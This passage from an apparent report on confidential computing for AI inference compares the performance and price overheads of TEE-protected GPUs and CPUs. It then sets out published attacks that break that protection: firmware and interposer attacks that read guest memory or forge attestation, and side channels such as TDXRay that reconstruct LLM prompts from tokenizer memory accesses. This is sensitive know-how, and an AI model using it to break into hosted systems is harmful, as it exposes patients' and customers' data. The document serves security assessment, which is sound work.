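In *EnclaveX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) report the largest penalties on a Hopper GPU. On an H200 under TDX, the time between tokens grew by 74% for a single request and by 35% for batches of 64. They used NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM software and a compressed model with 8 billion weights, which keeps steps short. They don't say how much of the penalty better settings would remove.

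NVIDIA published figures for Qwen3.5-397B on a server with B300s, using the same kinds of software fixes as Asad and Grunseid. With 1,024-token prompts, protection reduced performance by 2% for four simultaneous requests and 7.5% for 128. With 8,192-token prompts, the loss was at most 3.6%. NVIDIA describes this as up to 98% of normal performance, which is true of its better results. NVIDIA also says it measured the wait for the first token, but the published table doesn't include it.

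More simultaneous requests raised the performance penalty in NVIDIA's test, while ETH Zurich found that larger batches lowered it. The number of GPUs probably explains the difference. On one GPU, the main slowdown is a fixed delay, which is spread across more users as their number grows. When a model runs across several GPUs, the traffic between them is also encrypted, and it grows with the number of users. The penalty also rose on Asad and Grunseid's tuned server, from no measurable loss with eight requests to 5.4% with 64.

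| Test | GPU | Model | Penalty in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | H100 and H200 | 8 billion weights | 7–9% of throughput |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | One H100 | 7 billion weights | 4–8% of throughput |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B | 15% and 17.5% of throughput |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | 8 billion weights | 35–74% more time between tokens |
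| Asad and Grunseid, tuned | Four or eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.5–3% of throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | One B200 | 8 billion weights | 34–39% of throughput |
| Yin and Wang, standard software | One B300 | Several | 13–28% of throughput when busy |
| NVIDIA, tuned | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B | 1–7.5% of throughput |

A hospital that installs a standard model server and turns on confidential mode should expect to lose 15 to 40% of performance on a busy Blackwell GPU. If it has an engineer who knows the fixes, or a provider that has already applied them, it can plausibly keep the loss below 8%.

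### Rental prices

Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing* lists a surcharge on top of the normal rent. For a machine with one H100 GPU, 26 virtual CPUs and 234 gigabytes of memory, the surcharge is $1.10 an hour on demand, including 98 cents for the GPU. At spot prices, which apply to spare capacity that Google can take back, it is about 44 cents. Such a machine rents for roughly $2 to $3 an hour on the spot market, so the surcharge adds 15 to 22% to the spot price.

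Wang and colleagues tested this type of machine. Together, the surcharge and the throughput loss they measured make each token 35 to 48% more expensive than on an ordinary machine.

Azure doesn't appear to charge extra for confidential GPUs everywhere. CloudPrice's *Standard NCC40ads H100 v5* lists the confidential H100 machine at $6.98 an hour in one US region, and its *Standard NC40ads H100 v5* lists the ordinary version at the same price. The confidential machine has slower disk access and lacks Azure's accelerated networking. At equal hourly prices, the 4 to 8% throughput loss that ETH Zurich measured on Azure would make each token cost only about 4 to 8% more.

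A small service may not need a GPU. ETH Zurich compared the cost of a million tokens at Google's spot prices and found that a confidential GPU cost up to twice as much as a confidential CPU when the model handled one request at a time. The costs were equal at 128 requests at a time, and the GPU was cheaper for longer prompts. A clinic that sends an occasional short question to a small model could save money by using a confidential CPU.

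### Start-up, tools and choice of hardware

Confidential virtual machines take longer to start. *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) cites earlier work in which start-up times rose by up to 231% with SEV-SNP and 394% with TDX. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), an ordinary virtual machine started in about 6.5 seconds and a confidential one in about 18 seconds, based on the paper's ratios.

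Estimates of attestation time vary because they cover different checks. Checking only the CPU's report typically takes less than 10 milliseconds, according to the serverless study. Schambach and colleagues measured about 1.2 seconds for the CPU and GPU together. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, the same two checks took 8.3 seconds with NVIDIA's software, and checking the model took another 15.6 seconds. A server normally runs these checks once, when it starts, and can reuse the results. The delay matters more to services that start a new machine for each job.

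Engineers also lose their GPU profiling tools in confidential mode, and some of the remaining timers can return negative durations. Bad timings can also slow the server, because model servers time several versions of the same calculation and pick the one that appears fastest. Asad and Grunseid replaced these timers with the GPU's main clock. They also found that leftover state from a previous run could distort a test. One workload that seemed to lose 16% of its performance lost only 2% after a restart.

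Customers who want confidential GPUs have fewer machines to choose from. The Azure series Microsoft describes has one H100 per virtual machine. Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* listed confidential H100s in one machine type and three zones. The ETH Zurich team notes that older and cheaper GPUs such as the A100 have no confidential mode, and that customers can't split a confidential H100 into smaller slices. A customer with a small model may therefore pay for a large GPU and leave most of it idle.

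There are signs of improvement. *Google Cloud Expands Confidential Computing for AI Workloads Globally* (2026) reported in July that Google's RTX PRO 6000 machines were available in preview in all its regions. Yin and Wang ran two confidential guests side by side on one B300 server, each with two GPUs, so providers may not always have to rent out all eight GPUs together.

### Work that remains expensive

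Even with tuned software, confidential computing still reduces performance by about 14% when a model spread over many GPUs gives short answers. A hospital that used such a server to sort messages into "urgent" and "not urgent" would lose at least this much performance, since almost all the work is reading prompts. A smaller model on one GPU would avoid the encrypted traffic between GPUs.

Overhead is also high for models that don't fit in GPU memory, because the server has to keep sending weights over the slow encrypted link. When a large model runs on two CPUs instead, ETH Zurich found that TDX adds 12 to 24% overhead. The overhead of SGX reached 230%, mainly because its software placed data in the wrong processor's memory.

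Protection probably slows AI work most when the work is spread over several servers. *Confidential LLM Inference* cites a limit of 3 gigabytes a second between confidential GPU machines, compared with 40 between ordinary ones. If two servers had to exchange 82 gigabytes in each training step (41 billion weights at two bytes each), the transfer alone would take 27 seconds instead of two. Asad and Grunseid's eight-GPU server finished a whole step of that size in under 16 seconds. The most useful missing measurement for anyone planning to train a large model is a direct test of training across servers.

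The Blackwell figures need independent checking, since they come from NVIDIA and two companies in the confidential computing business. Yin and Wang had the B300 for a limited time and ran most tests once. Wang and colleagues reported averages and medians but not the slowest 1% of requests, which are often the ones users complain about. None of these tests used a GPU with direct access to the guest's memory.

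## Can the cloud operator break the isolation?

Paying 5 or 15% more per token for hardware isolation makes sense only if it keeps the operator out. Researchers have broken this isolation many times, including on fully updated chips, and two teams published new attacks in November 2026. Some of these attacks let the host read a guest's memory. Others let the host forge the signed report, so an unprotected machine passes for a protected one.

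Either result would expose an AI service. An operator who can read the guest's memory gets the prompts and the GPU's keys. With a forged report, the operator doesn't need to break in, because the hospital would encrypt its letter with a key the operator controls, and a model owner's key broker would release the key to the weights.

### An early break of SGX

Jo Van Bulck of KU Leuven and colleagues published Foreshadow, an attack on Intel's SGX, in 2018. SGX relied on the processor to block all other programs from reading enclave data. But to save time, a processor starts on the next instructions before it has finished checking whether the current one is allowed, and discards the work if the check fails. Foreshadow used the time before the check finished to access enclave data that was still in readable form in the processor's fastest cache. The discarded work left traces in the cache, and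 the team could recover the data from them by timing memory accesses.

The attacker only had to run software on the same machine. The team extracted the keys that Intel's own enclave used to sign attestation reports, and could then sign reports for enclaves that didn't exist. Intel updated its microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions, to clear the cache when the processor leaves an enclave. It also replaced the keys, so customers could tell updated machines from vulnerable ones.

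### Disturbing a guest while it runs

A host can also attack a confidential virtual machine without reading its memory. Heckler, which Benedict Schlüter and colleagues at ETH Zurich published in 2024, used interrupts, the signals that make a processor stop and deal with an event. The hypervisor has to deliver some interrupts to the guest, for example when a network packet arrives. Linux also had an old interrupt that programs used to request a service from the kernel, and the kernel put its answer in a register. A malicious hypervisor could send that interrupt at the right moment, so that the kernel's answer overwrote the result of a password check. The team got into guests without a password on both SEV-SNP and TDX.

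Linux developers fixed this by making confidential guests reject that interrupt when it comes from outside the guest. The fix is in the guest's kernel, so customers can install it without the operator's help. They can also check for it if their measurement covers the kernel.

StackWarp attacks the guest at a lower level, through its stack pointer. A running program keeps temporary values in an area of memory called the stack, and the stack pointer marks its current place there. AMD's processors track this pointer in a component called the stack engine. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) found that the host could use the stack engine to move a guest's stack pointer, so that the guest reads the wrong value even though nobody has touched its encrypted memory.

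According to The Hacker News (2026), the team recovered an RSA-2048 private key from one faulty signature, bypassed two password checks and ran code in the guest's kernel. One faulty signature is enough because RSA software usually computes a signature in two halves, one for each of two secret primes. If only one half goes wrong, an attacker can use the error to find one of the primes and then calculate the rest of the key.

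StackWarp requires control of the host, which a rogue employee or a skilled intruder might have, according to SecurityWeek. AMD released microcode for its main server processors in July and October 2025, and its advisory, *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, lists the version numbers that an attestation report should show. AMD rated the flaw 3.2 out of 10, or "low", on one version of the standard severity scale and 4.6 on a newer one. Both scales give a lower score when an attacker needs high privileges. That makes sense for most software, but confidential computing assumes an attacker who already has those privileges, so the scores are of little use to a customer.

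### The table that AMD's security processor failed to write

The Fabricked, Staleus and Mior attacks target AMD's security processor, which sets up the protection for every guest on the machine. An AMD server processor consists of several smaller chips joined by an internal network, the Infinity Fabric. Part of this network routes data to either memory or a device such as a graphics card. The boot firmware (also called BIOS or UEFI) sets some of these routes when the server starts. AMD doesn't trust this firmware because it comes from the server's maker or the cloud company.

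In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) found two faults that together let malicious firmware misdirect the security processor's writes. The security processor never checked that the firmware had locked the routes. When the security processor wrote to memory, the network checked the routes for devices first.

Researchers misdirected the writes that set up the Reverse Map Table, which records who owns each page of memory. The writes never reached the table, so it kept the hypervisor's own values, yet the chip reported a successful start. SEV-SNP relies on entries in the table to stop the hypervisor from editing it. Because those entries were never written, the hypervisor could edit the table freely.

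Schlüter and colleagues then showed two uses for this access. One was to switch on debugging for a guest. The security processor keeps an encrypted record for each guest, which includes the setting that allows debugging. The hypervisor couldn't write a chosen value into this record without the key, but changing the ciphertext scrambles the decrypted bits, so each attempt has an even chance of switching debugging on. In 1,006 trials, this took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds. The hypervisor could then ask the security processor to decrypt the guest's memory. The guest wouldn't notice, because it had checked its report earlier, when debugging was still off.

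In the other demonstration, the team started an altered image and copied a clean image's measurement into the altered image's record. The security processor signed a report with the clean measurement every time, so even a key broker with a perfect policy would have released the model's key.

The Fabricked attack requires control of the hypervisor and the boot firmware, but no physical access. Some servers run only firmware signed by the board's maker, which would probably stop an intruder who had taken over only the hypervisor. This check wouldn't stop a cloud company that designs its own boards and can sign its own firmware. The researchers tested the attack on their own server rather than a rented cloud machine, partly because corrupted firmware could have ruined the rented one.

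AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes the flaw as affecting "some Zen 5-based products", but also lists fixes for the Zen 3 and Zen 4 generations. Customers can check for the fix in an attestation report, where the SEV-SNP firmware's security version must be at least 5 on the EPYC 9005 series and at least 28 on the 9004 series. The sample policy from Bartock and colleagues, which had its firmware check turned off, was for Intel machines, but the same setting on an AMD machine would let an unpatched server pass attestation.

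### Staleus and Mior

*Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) needs only control of the hypervisor. The newest copy of a value is often in a processor core's cache and hasn't reached the memory chips yet, so the hardware normally checks the caches whenever any part of the chip reads memory. Schlüter and Shinde found a setting that let the hypervisor turn this check off for the security processor, which then worked with outdated data. They again used this to switch on debugging in a protected guest.

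The Staleus researchers report that their attack always succeeded on the two chips they tested, one Zen 4 and one Zen 5. AMD's advisory, *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, describes the attack as less serious, with a score of 4.0 and a note that practical attacks depend on precise timing. Both may be accurate, but a hypervisor decides when its guests run, so it can time an attack precisely more easily than most attackers can. AMD released the fix in the same platform firmware that fixed Fabricked on Zen 4 and Zen 5. The advisory doesn't list a value to check for in an attestation report. The minimum version for Fabricked is a reasonable but imperfect substitute, because an operator can load new SEV-SNP firmware without installing the rest of the update.

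In *Mior* (2026), another ETH Zurich team, which included some of the Fabricked researchers, attacked the start-up process again. They redirected the security processor's writes to a device that could return the same values when read. The security processor's start-up checks passed even though part of the real table stayed empty.

*New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes two attacks that worked on an AMD Zen 5 chip with Ciphertext Hiding turned on. The researchers think Zen 3 and Zen 4 may also be vulnerable, but couldn't test them. Mior needs control of the hypervisor and boot firmware, plus a suitable device. The researchers used a graphics card, and an AI server usually has several. They switched on debugging in all 1,000 attempts and also gave a malicious guest the measurement of a harmless one.

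The researchers say Mior is unrelated to the fix for Fabricked. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026), from the same group, also abused the internal network, this time by making the security processor write the attacker's values. As *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* describes, these attacks are possible because AMD designed the network when everyone trusted the boot firmware and hypervisor, and both can still change its settings. The group thinks there are too many interdependent settings to test exhaustively, so more attacks of this kind seem likely.

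Intel looks stronger here partly because researchers can study less of its system. Schlüter and colleagues chose AMD because it publishes documentation and some source code, whereas Intel's equivalent check is proprietary. Google's reviewers examined malicious boot firmware on TDX and found no weakness, but complained about missing specifications and code. Intel may have the better design, since it signs the software that performs this check, but the small number of published attacks on a closed system doesn't show that.

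Skyfall, which became public in the same week as Mior, reads data out of AMD's caches, much as Foreshadow did on Intel chips. When a hypervisor deliberately makes a guest fail to start, the processor loads part of the guest's saved state before the failure and skips the usual clean-up. Researchers from ETH Zurich and Google recovered register values and a disk-encryption key from a test guest. To get the key, they changed the guest's kernel to pause at a convenient moment, but they say a real attacker could step through the guest instead. *SKYFALL* reports that the method also exposed decrypted microcode patches.

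### What a patch tells the customer

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Chips | Fix | Visible in attestation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow, 2018 | Software on the same machine | Intel chips with SGX at the time | Microcode and new keys | Yes |
| Heckler, 2024 | Hypervisor | AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX | Guest's Linux kernel | Yes, if the measurement covers the kernel |
| StackWarp, January 2026 | Hypervisor | AMD EPYC | Microcode, July and October 2025 | Yes |
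| Fabricked, April 2026 | Hypervisor and boot firmware | AMD Zen 3, 4 and 5 | Firmware, November and December 2025 | Yes |
| Staleus, June 2026 | Hypervisor | AMD Zen 4 and 5 | Firmware, November and December 2025 | AMD's advisory gives no value |
| Mior, November 2026 | Hypervisor, boot firmware and a device | AMD Zen 5, possibly Zen 3 and 4 | SEV firmware in August 2026, platform firmware planned for December | Probably, through the firmware version |
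| Skyfall, November 2026 | Hypervisor | AMD EPYC | Microcode in August 2026, platform firmware planned for November | Probably, through the microcode version |

The usual way of handling security flaws works badly in confidential computing. Researchers normally tell the manufacturer first, the manufacturer sends out a fix, and the public learns the details later. Schlüter and colleagues point out that here, the cloud providers who must install the fix are also the possible attackers. AMD gave server makers the first fixes for Fabricked and Staleus on 26 November 2025. It published its advisory on Fabricked four and a half months later and its advisory on Staleus more than six months later. In the meantime, anyone who had the new firmware could have compared it with the old version to find the flaw, while customers didn't know to insist on the new version.

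Requiring a certain version also assumes that the chip reports its version correctly. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the root secret from which the signing keys of Zen 3 EPYC processors are derived. Anyone with this secret should be able to calculate the keys for later versions too, and could then sign a report that falsely shows the chip as fully patched. A version check can't rule this out, so customers who consider the operator a threat have a reason to avoid Zen 3 machines.

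### Equal data, equal ciphertext

An attacker with an interposer on the memory connection sees only encrypted data, and what they can learn from it depends on how the processor encrypts it. AMD and Intel server chips use deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext.

Suppose a guest stores each patient's triage result at one memory address, with 1 for urgent and 0 for not urgent. The processor might turn 0 at that address into 9F3C and 1 into 41B7. If the wire carries 41B7, 9F3C, 9F3C and 41B7 for four patients, the observer knows that the first and last had the same result. If the observer also knows that the first patient was urgent, the other three results are no longer secret. The observer never learns the encryption key. (Real chips encrypt 16 bytes at a time, so this works well only for data that takes a few predictable forms.)

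Signing keys are vulnerable because the software that uses them handles the secret in small pieces. To sign a message in the scheme that Intel uses for attestation, the software picks a new secret number, k, and calculates a value s such that:

s × k = z + r × d

In the equation sk = z + rd, d is the private key, r and s make up the signature, and z comes from the message. An outsider may know r, s and z, so if k leaks, d is the only unknown. For example, ignoring the wrap-around arithmetic of the real scheme, if z = 41, r = 3, s = 11 and k = 10, then 110 = 41 + 3d, so d = 23.

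The software fills a table in memory with precomputed values, then looks up one entry for each piece of k. An observer who has seen the encrypted table entries can recognise which one the software fetches and so learn k piece by piece.

In September 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed WireTap, an attack that used this weakness to extract a signing key from Intel's SGX on servers with DDR4 memory. The extraction took less than 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs. In October, the researchers extended the method to the newer DDR5 memory in an attack called TEE.fail. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report that one signature was enough to leak an Intel key on a machine with Intel's highest trust status, "UpToDate".

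The TEE.fail attack used mostly second-hand equipment that cost under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price at about $170,000. It also extracted signing keys from a guest on AMD's Zen 5 with Ciphertext Hiding turned on, because that feature restricts only the hypervisor, not a device on the memory bus.

### How a CPU key vouches for an unprotected GPU

Intel's SGX and TDX both rely on one Intel-signed enclave to certify the keys that sign attestation reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted that enclave's key, so they could sign a TDX report with any contents they liked, on any computer.

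A customer with a confidential GPU has to check both NVIDIA's report on the GPU and Intel's report on the guest. Researchers forged Intel's report and passed off a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. Both reports would have looked valid to a customer, while the AI work ran with no protection. The researchers demonstrated this with two programs built on Phala's open-source tools, one of them a chat interface for a language model.

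The attack worked without breaking NVIDIA's chip because the GPU's report doesn't establish which machine the GPU is attached to, and the software that should establish this was the attacker's own. A hospital checking such a service would have seen nothing wrong and sent its letter to an ordinary GPU, where the operator could read it.

### Interposers that change what memory holds

WireTap and TEE.fail only listen. An active interposer also interferes, and defeats the chip's assumption that memory returns what the processor last wrote.

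Battering RAM, an attack by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, works on DDR4 servers with Intel SGX or AMD SEV-SNP. It uses an interposer that passes all the start-up checks and only later redirects protected addresses to places the attacker controls. The device cost $50, according to The Hacker News (2025). On SGX, the attack gave the researchers read and write access to enclave memory. KU Leuven notes that Intel and AMD had fixed a related 2024 attack, BadRAM, in software.

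The redirection doesn't work on DDR5, but *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer that makes the memory discard selected writes. Server chips can't detect this because their memory encryption doesn't check freshness, meaning whether data is the latest version. The Reverse Map Table stops a hypervisor from putting back the hospital's old list of permitted users. But if the memory discards the write that removed the dismissed employee, the old list stays in memory and decrypts normally.

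On Intel machines, the team used dropped writes to corrupt the tables that translate a guest's memory addresses. With TDX's default memory protection, they could read a victim's memory and then put everything back so the victim saw no sign of the attack. TDX's stronger mode stopped them from tampering with other people's guests, but they could still start a malicious guest of their own and give it the measurement of a trusted one. The parts cost $159 per device, and installation takes minutes. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect on AMD as more limited.

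| Attack | Chips tested | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key |
| Battering RAM, autumn 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | $50 | Access to SGX enclave memory, corruption or replay of encrypted memory |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key, signing keys from an AMD guest |
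| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | $159 in parts | A TDX guest's memory, forged TDX measurements |

The costs don't include the researchers' time, which was surely the largest expense. But the DDRop team has published its designs and code, so the next attacker won't have to repeat that work.

### Whether physical attacks count

Intel and AMD consider all of these physical attacks out of scope. Intel didn't assign vulnerability numbers to WireTap or Battering RAM, and says relying parties should understand how the platforms they trust are physically protected. This position has some merit, since every security product has limits, AMD stated this one in 2020, and a server in a guarded building is much harder to reach than a laptop in a café.

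De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is meant to protect data "even from the cloud provider", which has physical access to the servers. They say technicians, contractors, people who handle a server during delivery, and staff acting under a government order could get brief access to it. Chuang and colleagues found that chipmakers design server TEEs for data centres whose operators provide the physical security, but many services built on them use TEEs so that customers don't have to trust an operator at all.

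The researchers have the better argument about the advertising, because few hospitals read a chipmaker's threat model before they sign a contract.

Dionna Glaze, who worked on attestation at Google before moving to Apple, takes a view between the two. The Ritual engineer's essay quotes Glaze as calling it a bad idea to remove the host from the trust boundary, and as describing the technology's purpose as "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". This goal is more modest, and the attacks only partly undermine it. One administrator can carry out an order to copy a database, but installing an interposer involves several people, any of whom might talk. With a $159 device available, however, the difficulty of compelled disclosure depends more on people and procedures than on equipment.

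### Guards, ledgers and better encryption

The Ritual engineer describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres. These measures make it very unlikely that a stranger could attach anything to a memory module. They protect less against an employee who is allowed to open servers, and they don't protect against the company itself deciding to do it.

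Guards also can't stop an attacker from extracting the key of a server bought elsewhere and forging reports with it. The attacker would have to get customers to connect to the impostor server, which is easy for a dishonest operator and possible for an intruder who controls the provider's network. According to the essay, reports from Google's TDX and SEV-SNP machines carry no Google signature tying the processor to a Google building, so a customer can't tell from the report alone whether the processor is in one.

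A list of approved chips blocks this route, as Apple's hardware ledger does for Private Cloud Compute. Intel has proposed that operators sign a statement for each processor they control, and Chuang and colleagues say some blockchain projects already check locations or approved chips. But a list relies on the operator's honesty about which machines it owns, and it doesn't cover later tampering with them. Guards and ledgers together therefore work well against outsiders, but the customer still has to trust the operator.

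Only better memory encryption would change that. The processor could mix a counter into each encryption, so that the same data would encrypt differently each time, and check the counter on each read to detect dropped writes. Intel's older SGX chips for desktop computers had this kind of protection, but only for small amounts of memory. Intel gave it up on servers to raise the limit from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. If each 64-byte line of memory needed an 8-byte counter, a 1-terabyte server would use 125 gigabytes for counters, and the processor would need extra memory accesses to check them.

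A software update can't add any of this, because the encryption engine is part of the chip. Intel recommends the stronger TDX mode against attacks like Battering RAM, and customers should ask for it, but it doesn't hide repeated ciphertext or stop DDRop's forged measurements. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel plans to improve attestation for TDX as it retires SGX. That might end the reliance on a single SGX enclave, but Intel hasn't given a date. RAND says a TEE for the most dangerous models must withstand physical attacks, so today's server chips aren't enough on their own.

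### What would settle the dispute

There appears to be no publicly known case of anyone using these attacks against a real customer. SentinelOne reports no activity in the wild for Staleus and no entry for it in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek considers a real StackWarp attack unlikely. These reports are mildly reassuring, since ransomware gangs have easier ways to make money.

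They are much weaker evidence about spies or a dishonest operator. A guest can't detect the change that Fabricked makes, and the DDRop team restored the victim's data afterwards. Interposer attacks are even less likely to show up in official counts, because the government's catalogue lists only flaws with a vulnerability number, and Intel didn't assign one to WireTap or Battering RAM.

A test in a working data centre would provide better evidence than waiting for a real attack. A cloud company could let an outside team try to install a harmless interposer with the access of an ordinary technician, and publish how far the team got and who noticed. It could also have outsiders inspect a random sample of servers, including retired ones, for added hardware. If the team failed and the inspections found nothing, that would support the vendors' view that a data centre's physical security can prevent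 such attacks. If the team installed the device and left unnoticed, the exclusion of such attacks from the threat model would look like a serious gap in the product.

Researchers will presumably soon try the existing interposers on AMD's EPYC 9006 chips, for which AMD advertises mitigations. If the interposers fail, AMD will have shown that a server chip can resist cheap physical attacks at an acceptable cost, and other chipmakers will find it harder to call such attacks out of scope.

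Until then, a customer can get part of the answer from the contract. A hospital could ask its provider to state in writing whether "the operator cannot access your data" covers a technician who opens the server, which minimum firmware versions the provider guarantees, and how soon it will install fixes that AMD or Intel has not yet made public.

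## Can prompts leak while memory stays encrypted?

An operator can learn what a guest is working on without reading its memory or forging a report. Encryption hides the contents of memory, but not which addresses the guest uses, when it uses them, or how much data it sends over the network. The hypervisor still allocates the guest's memory and controls when the guest runs, and the host and guest share the processor's caches. Security researchers call this kind of leak a side channel.

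How much a side channel reveals depends on the program. A language model spends most of its time multiplying by the same weights in the same order, whatever the user typed. According to *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026), researchers have traditionally considered language models resistant to side channels for this reason. But a few steps access different parts of memory for different words. The server looks up pieces of the prompt in a table, and later looks up each token of the answer to turn it back into text. Some servers also skip parts of the model that a given word doesn't need.

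### How a table lookup reveals a word

Suppose a model's vocabulary has only four words: flu, cancer, urgent and routine. A public formula sorts them into two groups, and the tokeniser stores each group as a chain of entries. Flu comes before cancer in one chain, and urgent comes before routine in the other. To find a word's number, the tokeniser starts at the head of the word's chain and reads each entry until it finds the word. Suppose also that each entry is on its own page of memory.

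| Word in the prompt | Entries the tokeniser reads | Pages the operator sees in use |
|---|---|---|
| flu | flu | A |
| cancer | flu, then cancer | A, B |
| urgent | urgent | C |
| routine | urgent, then routine | C, D |

If the operator records C, then A, then B, the prompt was "urgent cancer". The pages can stay encrypted throughout, because the operator only needs to know where each entry is.

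In a paper for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into TDXRay, a working attack on Intel TDX. The attacker controls the hypervisor, without physical access to the hardware. TDX lets a hypervisor temporarily block pages of a guest's memory, which operators need when moving guests between servers. If the guest tries to use a blocked page, it stops, and the attacker learns which page it was. The hypervisor can then unblock that page, block the others and let the guest run until it stops again.

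A real page holds about 59 entries from Llama 3.2's vocabulary, so the attacker also needs to know which part of the page the guest used. To find out, the hypervisor tries to read the page. TDX returns a fixed pattern instead of the data, but the read takes longer if the guest has recently used the same 64-byte line. Reading an unused line took about 350 clock cycles, and on one chip a line the guest had read took over 150 more.

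The attacker first has to find the table in the guest's memory. Hornetz and colleagues did this by sending prompts of their own. One repeated a word about ten times, another repeated it twice as often, and a third used a different word. A page was a candidate if its use doubled from the first prompt to the second and it stayed idle during the third. Finding all 2,175 pages took about six hours, and the result stays valid until the program restarts. The operator of a public chat service can easily send such prompts. Sending them to a hospital's private server that accepts requests only from staff would be harder.

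### What TDXRay recovered

The researchers sent 500 one-sentence questions, once each. A separate language model cleaned up the raw output, which also contains fragments that the tokeniser tries along the way, such as "rev" and "erse" for "reverse". The researchers recovered 287 questions exactly with Llama 3.2 and 316 with Google's Gemma 3. On average, the recovered text was 91.5% similar to the original for Llama and 94.2% for Gemma, based on how many characters would have to change to turn one into the other. For each model, fewer than 30 questions came out more than half wrong.

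In a second test, with 500 invented customer profiles, the team recovered the card number, expiry date and security code together in 79.2% of cases with Llama and 93.6% with Gemma. The victim would probably not have noticed a delay, since tokenising one of the earlier questions under surveillance took an average of 62 milliseconds with Llama and 346 with Gemma.

The team tested the attack on a quiet machine, where the guest had one processor core and ran a model with 1 billion weights in the program llama.cpp. A commercial server tokenises prompts from many users on several cores, and the team didn't measure how well the attack would separate those prompts. The recovery rates also apply only if the attacker has found the table, although that step was nearly perfect in tests with Llama.

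A confidential GPU wouldn't stop the attack, because the tokeniser runs on the CPU and finishes before the GPU starts. The researchers ran the model on the CPU as well, so they didn't demonstrate this directly, but the attack uses nothing that happens after tokenising. Encrypting the weights wouldn't help either, because the attacker needs only the vocabulary. A secret vocabulary would defeat the current attack, but most private models start from a public model and keep its vocabulary.

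Answers can leak the same way. Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026), in *Detokenization Leaks*, reconstructed answers on laptops and desktops by watching the table that turns output tokens back into text. Their attack program had no special rights and shared a processor core with the model server. They didn't attack a TEE, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the cloud, but a hostile hypervisor has more control over its victim than their program had.

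A language model uses a table to convert token numbers into the lists of numbers it calculates with. *I Know What You Said* (2025) describes an attack on this table that recovered answers from llama.cpp with 94.8% similarity and prompts with 82.7%. The attack works only when the table is in CPU memory.

### When the server skips inactive neurons

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units called neurons. In some models, most neurons output zero for any given token and so add nothing to the result. To save time, serving software such as PowerInfer does not read the weights those neurons would use next, so which weights it reads depends on the token.

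In most of the models that Jo and colleagues tested, each neuron has 4,096 outgoing weights of two bytes each, which fill two 4-kilobyte pages. By blocking one of those pages, the hypervisor can tell whether the neuron was active. Watching several neurons gives a pattern of ones and zeros for each token. With 15 neurons there are 32,768 possible patterns, just enough in theory to tell apart the 32,000 tokens in the smallest vocabularies tested. In practice some tokens share a pattern, so the attacker has to watch more than 15 neurons.

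The researchers attacked PowerInfer in a TDX guest with 16 virtual processors. They didn't need to send any prompts. The host supplies the guest's virtual disk, so they could see when the guest loaded a given part of the model file and then track which page it was on. They later ran the same model on their own machine to rank the likely next tokens and chose the first one whose pattern matched.

They scored the result with BLEU, a measure from machine translation. BLEU compares runs of tokens, usually one to four tokens long, in two texts and gives 1 for a perfect match. Because one wrong token causes a mismatch in every run that contains it, a single error in a 50-token text lowers the score to about 0.95. With 100 first-layer neurons, the attack scored above 0.95 for all five models on all five sets of text.

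Monitoring those 100 neurons slowed the model by 3.7 to 7.2%, while monitoring the whole first layer slowed it by 33 to 114%. A customer would struggle to notice the smaller slowdown, since TDX alone slowed CPU inference by 5.5 to 11% in the ETH Zurich tests.

The errors may matter more than the scores suggest. With 40 neurons, the attack reconstructed "19 April 1984" in one prompt as "19 April 2001". The attacker's model fills gaps with likely text, so its mistakes look as convincing as correct words. An attacker could trust the gist of a stolen medical letter more than its dates and doses.

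SparSEEty applies to a narrower set of services than TDXRay does. The tests covered CPU inference with one serving system that skips inactive neurons, and each guest served one user. The attacker also needs the model's weights. Two of the five models, Llama 2 and Gemma, naturally have few inactive neurons, so the researchers made the software ignore the weakest half of their neurons.

Some obvious defenses don't block the attack reliably. When a model used a private fine-tuned add-on that the attacker had never seen, the attacker only had to watch more neurons. With up to 400, the attack still scored above 0.91 on every model. In a simulation of a server that keeps the busier half of each layer's neurons on a GPU, where the attacker can't observe them, the attack still scored perfectly on three models but fell to 0.03 on one.

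Running the whole model on a GPU or turning off the skipping removes this leak, though the latter can cut speed by up to half. A clinic that rents a confidential CPU to save money should still turn off the skipping when processing patients' letters.

### What an eavesdropper sees on the network

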